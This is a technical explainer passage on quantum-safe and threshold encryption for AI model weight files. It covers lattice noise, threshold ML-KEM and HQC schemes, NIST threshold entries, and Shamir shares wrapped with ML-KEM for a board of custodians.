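### Wrapped keys that a thief has already copied

Suppose a thief copies an encrypted model whose header contains the ElGamal-wrapped file key in 2026, and gets access to a quantum computer in 2040. The thief calculates the private key, unwraps the file key and decrypts the weights.

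The developer can do nothing about that copy in the meantime, so it has to adopt quantum-safe wrapping before such a computer exists, by as many years as the weights need to stay secret. Fourteen-year-old weights would probably have little commercial value, but a developer worried about misuse may still want to protect them.

Signatures on file headers are less urgent to replace. Nobody can use a quantum computer in 2040 to tamper with a file loaded in 2026, and by 2040 the loading software can require a newer kind of signature.

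A developer who can't change the encryption yet can store the wrapped keys on the holders' servers instead of in the file headers. A thief who copies just the weight file then gets only AES ciphertext.

### Encryption with noise

Most quantum-safe replacements for ElGamal use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many of them are based on a system that Oded Regev published in 2005. Its security comes from small random errors, called noise, in a set of equations.

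A toy version works modulo 101 and has the private key 17. The public key is a list of pairs. In each pair, the second number is 17 times the first, plus an error of 1 or −1:

- (23, 89), because 23 × 17 = 88 and the error is 1
- (40, 73), because 40 × 17 = 74 and the error is −1
- (67, 29), because 67 × 17 = 28 and the error is 1.

To encrypt one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of pairs, then adds 50 to the second number if the bit is 1. With the first and last pairs, a 1 becomes (90, 67). The recipient computes 67 − 90 × 17 = 52. This is closer to 50 than to 0, so the bit is 1. The remaining 2 is the sum of the two errors.

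Without the errors, anyone could find the key by division. In a real system the key is a list of hundreds of numbers. Finding it from equations with these errors is called the learning with errors problem, which no known algorithm solves efficiently, even on a quantum computer.

Decryption consists mainly of multiplying by the key, so Shamir shares work here too. On the line 17 + 8x, with all arithmetic modulo 101, holders 1 and 2 have the shares 25 and 33. They return 90 × 25 = 28 and 90 × 33 = 41. The combiner computes 2 × 28 − 41 = 15, which equals 90 × 17, then subtracts it from 67 to get 52, as before.

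This simple version isn't safe. An attacker can divide 28 by 90 to get holder 1's share. Even the combined result reveals the key. If the attacker submits the public pair (23, 89) as a ciphertext, the result is 1, which is that pair's error. Subtracting it from 89 and dividing by 23 gives the key, 17. A real key would take hundreds of such requests. When one person has the whole key, they round the result to 0 or 50 in private, so nobody else sees the error.

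### How much noise the holders must add

Holders can hide their shares and the key's errors by adding their own noise. If holder 1 adds 3 and holder 2 subtracts 2, they return 31 and 39. The combiner then gets 67 − (2 × 31 − 39) = 44, which is still closest to 50.

Lagrange coefficients can magnify this noise. For holders 1 and 3, the coefficients are 3/2 and −1/2, or 52 and 50 modulo 101. If holder 1 adds noise of 1, the result shifts by 52 and the combiner reads a 0 instead of a 1. Designers therefore choose the holders' points carefully, use a kind of sharing with small coefficients, or have each holder apply its coefficient before adding noise.

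A little noise doesn't hide the key completely. Suppose the error is 1, and the noise added to hide it is equally likely to be any whole number from −20 to 20. The total is then 21 in one case out of 41, and a total of 21 shows that the error was positive. The traditional solution, called noise flooding, is to add so much noise that this practically never happens. Keeping the probability below one in 2⁶⁰ requires noise that ranges over about 2⁶⁰ values.

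The modulus must be larger still, or the noise would make the message unrecoverable. ML-KEM, NIST's main standard for quantum-safe encryption, has a modulus of 3,329, which takes 12 bits. A modulus of more than 60 bits makes the equations easier to solve unless the key gets longer. *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB* (Boudgoust, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026) gives parameter rules that require the key's length to grow in proportion to the number of bits in the modulus. Five times as many bits therefore make a ciphertext roughly 25 times as large.

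Newer proofs allow much less noise because they treat each partial decryption as a hint about the key and show that the key is hard to find even with all the hints. An attacker who averages a million noisy answers reduces the noise about a thousandfold, so the noise in each answer must grow with the square root of the number of requests. The designer therefore usually has to set a maximum number of requests in advance.

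Micciancio and Suhl (2025), in *Simulation-Secure Threshold PKE from LWE with Polynomial Modulus*, also avoid flooding. Each server computes a partial decryption by itself, and the combiner adds them up. They prove that a small amount of added noise is enough if both it and the noise in the ciphertext follow a bell curve.

Hwang, Katsumata and colleagues (2026) say in *Proving Threshold Regev PKE from Adaptive Hint-MLWE* that the basic way to divide Regev's system has hardly changed in over a decade, and that only the security proofs have improved. They say their work is the first to combine a modulus of moderate size, one message from each holder, and compatibility with protection against chosen-ciphertext attacks. In their proof, the attacker can choose each request after seeing earlier hints, and finding the key is still as hard as a standard version of learning with errors.

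Their definition also lets the attacker see some partial decryptions of the ciphertext under attack. This matters if a thief who controls one holder in a 3-of-5 scheme tricks another into partially decrypting that ciphertext. The thief still needs one more partial decryption, but Shoup and Gennaro's definition doesn't cover this case.

Their paper is an August 2026 preprint, and so is the one by Zhang and colleagues. *Non-Interactive CCA2-Secure Threshold Cryptosystems* (Devevey, Libert and colleagues, 2021) left open how to build an adaptively secure lattice scheme with a moderate modulus. Zhang and colleagues claim to solve this problem. They offer two schemes, both with a limit on requests. One suits a small number of holders, works on asynchronous networks, and can be extended to cope with false answers. The other allows many more holders but needs messages to arrive on time. For five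 custodians, the guessing argument makes adaptive security a minor concern.

### Why ML-KEM is hard to share

NIST published ML-KEM in August 2024. According to Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues (2026), in *CRYPTREC*, it derives from an earlier design called Kyber and is meant to keep data confidential from attackers with large quantum computers. ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM. The sender's software produces a ciphertext and a random 32-byte secret, and the recipient's software recovers the secret from the ciphertext. The sender doesn't choose the secret but can use it to wrap a file key with AES.

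Underneath is a relative of Regev's system whose ciphertexts an attacker can alter in a controlled way. A draft specification of Kyber from the IETF (2024), the body that sets internet standards, warns against using this inner system alone for that reason. ML-KEM adds a check, which *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) describes:

1. The sender draws a random message and hashes it to get all the random numbers that the encryption needs.
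2. The recipient decrypts the ciphertext to get the message.
3. The recipient hashes the message and encrypts it again with the resulting numbers.
4. If the new ciphertext matches the one received, the recipient outputs the correct secret. Otherwise the output is random.

Nobody may see the message before the check passes, so holders of a divided key would have to keep the message in shares while they hash it, encrypt it again and compare the results.

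Hashing secret-shared data requires a lot of communication. ML-KEM uses the hash function SHA-3, whose core has 24 rounds of 1,600 AND operations each. Encrypting again in ML-KEM-768, the middle-sized version, runs this core eight times on secret data, which takes about 307,000 ANDs in at least 48 rounds of messages. If each party sends one bit per AND, it would send about 60 times as much data as for a block of AES-128 with the simplest method described earlier.

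Researchers have measured this approach on systems related to ML-KEM, though not on ML-KEM itself. *Adding Distributed Decryption and Key Generation to a Ring-LWE Based CCA* (Kraitsberg, Lindell and colleagues, 2018) divides the key of LIMA, another lattice system, among three parties. *A Lattice-Based IND-CCA Threshold KEM from the BCHK+ Transform* (Lapiha and Prest, 2025) compares the LIMA protocol, which takes 4.3 seconds and at least 114 rounds of messages, with a 2021 design called Gladius, which takes 5.0 seconds before network delays and about 136,500 rounds. Gladius's rounds would add over a minute at half a millisecond each, or nearly two hours at 50 milliseconds each.

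A few seconds would be acceptable for a wrapping key, because decrypting a terabyte of weights takes minutes anyway. Availability seems a bigger problem, because Kraitsberg and colleagues' protocol stops if a party cheats, so one dishonest holder can block every attempt to load the weights. The theory also has a gap, because the security proofs treat the hash as a perfectly random function, but parties can only compute a specific function on shares. Lapiha and Prest therefore call the security argument for Gladius heuristic.

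### Lattice schemes designed for sharing

Lapiha and Prest avoid shared hashing by using identity-based encryption, in which a sender encrypts to a name and whoever has a master key can derive the private key for that name. In their scheme, the holders share the master key:

1. The sender creates a signature key pair for a single use.
2. The sender encrypts a random message, using the public half of this pair as the name.
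3. The sender signs the ciphertext and attaches the signature and the public half.
4. Each holder checks the signature, then helps to derive the private key for that name.
5. The combiner decrypts the message with the derived key.

An attacker who alters the ciphertext has to sign it again with a new signature key, and therefore under a new name. The key derived for the new name doesn't decrypt the original ciphertext. The holders can check the signature without using their shares, which is the kind of test Shoup and Gennaro called for.

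The combiner then encrypts the message again and compares the result with the original ciphertext, as in ML-KEM, but with the message in the open. This check ensures that different groups of holders get the same result, and isn't needed for secrecy. Without it, a dishonest sender in the toy example could create a ciphertext that decrypts to 25, halfway between 0 and 50, so that the holders' noise would determine whether the combiner reads a 0 or a 1.

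Holders of a weight key may have to open the same wrapped key 200 times a day, and each request produces a slightly different private key for the same name. In some simpler kinds of identity-based encryption, an attacker could subtract one of these keys from another and eventually work out the master key. Lapiha and Prest chose a design in which the difference helps an attacker only with that one name.

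Lapiha and Prest's scheme has large ciphertexts, about 540 KiB according to Boudgoust and colleagues and 450 KiB according to Lapiha and Prest's own comparison. Boudgoust and colleagues simplified the scheme and cut the size to just under 30 KiB. They later found that their original parameters fell short of the claimed security level, and Boudgoust (2026) presented slightly larger corrected sizes in May.

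*Pilvi* takes a more direct route. In this variant of Regev's system by Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), each holder sends one partial decryption of 1 to 4 KB and doesn't communicate with the others. The table compares it with the corrected figures for Boudgoust and colleagues' scheme, all for 128-bit security:

| | Boudgoust and colleagues, without checkable answers | Boudgoust and colleagues, with checkable answers | Pilvi |
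|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | 28.5 KiB, plus a signature | 30.4 KiB, plus a signature | 14 to 58 KB |
| Most holders | 64 | 44 | 32 |
| Highest threshold | 32 | 32 | About half the holders |
| Limit on requests | 2⁴⁶, or 70 trillion | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 2⁶⁰ partial decryptions |
| Rounds of messages | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Proven against chosen-ciphertext attacks | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

The signature and its public key add 1.5 to 3.6 KiB. The last entry for Pilvi is an inference. Hwang and colleagues state that no earlier proof had all three of their properties, and Pilvi already had the other two.

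Checkable answers let the combiner identify a dishonest holder, who could otherwise spoil the result without being identified. The version with checkable answers uses a different kind of secret sharing that keeps the shares and answers small, so an answer that is too large is clearly false. *Amber* (Lapiha, 2026) reports that the version without checkable answers is secure against adaptive attackers and could serve nearly 1,024 holders. For a board of five custodians, though, checkable answers seem more useful.

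A company that loads its model 200 times a day would take about 460 years to reach the limit of 34 million requests. But an attacker with stolen credentials who sent 1,000 requests per second would reach it in about nine hours. The security proof would no longer apply beyond the limit, so the holders have to count requests and stop answering when they reach it.

The schemes by Lapiha and Prest and by Boudgoust and colleagues both need a dealer to create the master key and hand out its shares. Their ciphertexts aren't ML-KEM ciphertexts, and in January 2026 Lapiha listed compatibility with Kyber as future work.

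### Sharing a code-based key

HQC is a second quantum-safe KEM that NIST has chosen to standardise. It relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, so it would be a fallback if somebody found a fast attack on lattice systems. Decryption produces a codeword with errors, which the recipient corrects to get the message.

*Constant-Round Secure Distributed Decoding and HQC Threshold Decryption* (Giorgi, Laguillaumie and colleagues, 2026) presents the first protocol designed for decrypting HQC with a divided key. The holders correct the codeword while it stays in shares, so nobody sees the errors, which could reveal something about the key. This avoids the need for added noise. The number of rounds doesn't grow with the size of the codeword, but the holders do more complicated work than in Pilvi. Part of the codeword uses a Reed–Solomon code, the kind that can also correct false Shamir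 shares.

The paper is a preprint. HQC has the same re-encryption check as ML-KEM, so a complete threshold version must also handle shared hashing.

### Entries in NIST's call

NIST lists five threshold decryption entries that appear to be aimed at quantum-safe encryption:

| Entry | Basis | Preview round | Team says patents may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | Lattices | First | Yes |
| Kea | Isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves | First | No |
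| Adamas | Lattices | Third | No |
| THQC | HQC | Third | No |
| Holocron | Fully homomorphic encryption | Third | Yes |

All five are still previews. No team has submitted a full package, which must include a specification, open-source code and test results. Amber is based on the schemes by Lapiha and Prest and by Boudgoust and colleagues. Lapiha mentioned an optimised implementation among the remaining work.

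THQC and Holocron are the only entries in the class for encryption that NIST itself specifies, so they are the most relevant to compatibility with standard equipment. Holocron uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. In general, a server can use this to run a whole decryption, including the hashing, on an encrypted private key, and the holders then decrypt only the result. But fully homomorphic encryption usually relies on lattices too, so the holders again have to hide what their answers reveal. Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues, in *High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption*, say that all earlier solutions used noise flooding and that this has a significant drawback.

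### Shamir shares encrypted with ML-KEM

A developer can avoid sharing an ML-KEM key at all. Each holder can have an ordinary ML-KEM key pair, and the developer can split each file key and encrypt one share to each holder:

1. Each holder creates a key pair on its own device and sends the developer the public key.
2. The machine that saves the model splits the file key with Shamir's scheme, using fresh random coefficients.
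3. For each holder, it runs ML-KEM with that holder's public key and uses the resulting secret to encrypt the share with AES. The authentication tag also covers a label with the model's name and the holder's number.
4. It writes the five encrypted shares into the file header and deletes the plain ones.
5. To load the model, a machine sends each holder its encrypted share and a new ML-KEM public key, which serves as a transport key. Each holder that approves the request decrypts its share and encrypts it to the transport key.
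6. The machine combines three shares into the file key.

Every part is standard or decades old. Each holder has a complete private key and can run ML-KEM's check alone, so the holders never have to compute a hash on secret-shared data. If someone has altered a ciphertext, ML-KEM outputs a random secret, so the AES tag doesn't match. The label does the same job as in TDH2.

As with threshold decryption, an intruder on the loading machine gets only one file key, and each holder receives one request and sends one reply. Nobody has to run distributed key generation. A developer who doesn't yet fully trust ML-KEM can encrypt each share a second time with an older system, so a thief would have to break both.

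The simple design's header grows with the number of holders. A ciphertext in the largest version of ML-KEM takes 1,568 bytes, so each encrypted share takes about 1.6 KB and five take 8 KB. At a comparable security level, Boudgoust and colleagues' scheme needs about 65 KiB regardless of the number of holders. The simple design is more compact for up to about 40 holders, and even 100 holders would add just 160 KB to a terabyte file.

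A more serious weakness is that outsiders can't check whether the five encrypted shares belong to one file key. ML-KEM ciphertexts don't support the simple proofs that Schoenmakers used with discrete logarithms. The lattice scheme by Minh and colleagues has such proofs, but it uses its own kind of encryption. PiVer's hash-based version would let holders check their shares after decrypting them.

For a file key, a practical test may be enough. Before deleting the original weights, the saving machine can collect the shares from all five holders and check that they lie on one polynomial. The test exposes nothing new, because the machine already has the file key. A dishonest saving machine could fake the test, but it could just as easily leak the weights or encrypt the wrong ones.

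The main drawback is the work needed to change holders. Each model has its own set of shares, so when a holder leaves, the developer has to split every file key again and write new headers. With threshold ElGamal, the holders have only one set of shares to refresh.

Old headers also remain a risk, because a thief who steals one holder's private key this year and two others over the next five can open any header copied while those keys were in use. Refreshing shares would prevent this in threshold ElGamal. For the same protection here, the developer can leave the shares out of the header and have the holders store and refresh them. Each holder must then reliably store one share per model.

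For five custodians and a few dozen models, this extra work seems worthwhile to avoid both discrete logarithms and unfinished schemes. A developer with thousands of files and frequent staff changes would benefit more from a single shared key. If three holders are enough, running AES on shares already provides a shared key that is quantum-safe and easy to refresh.
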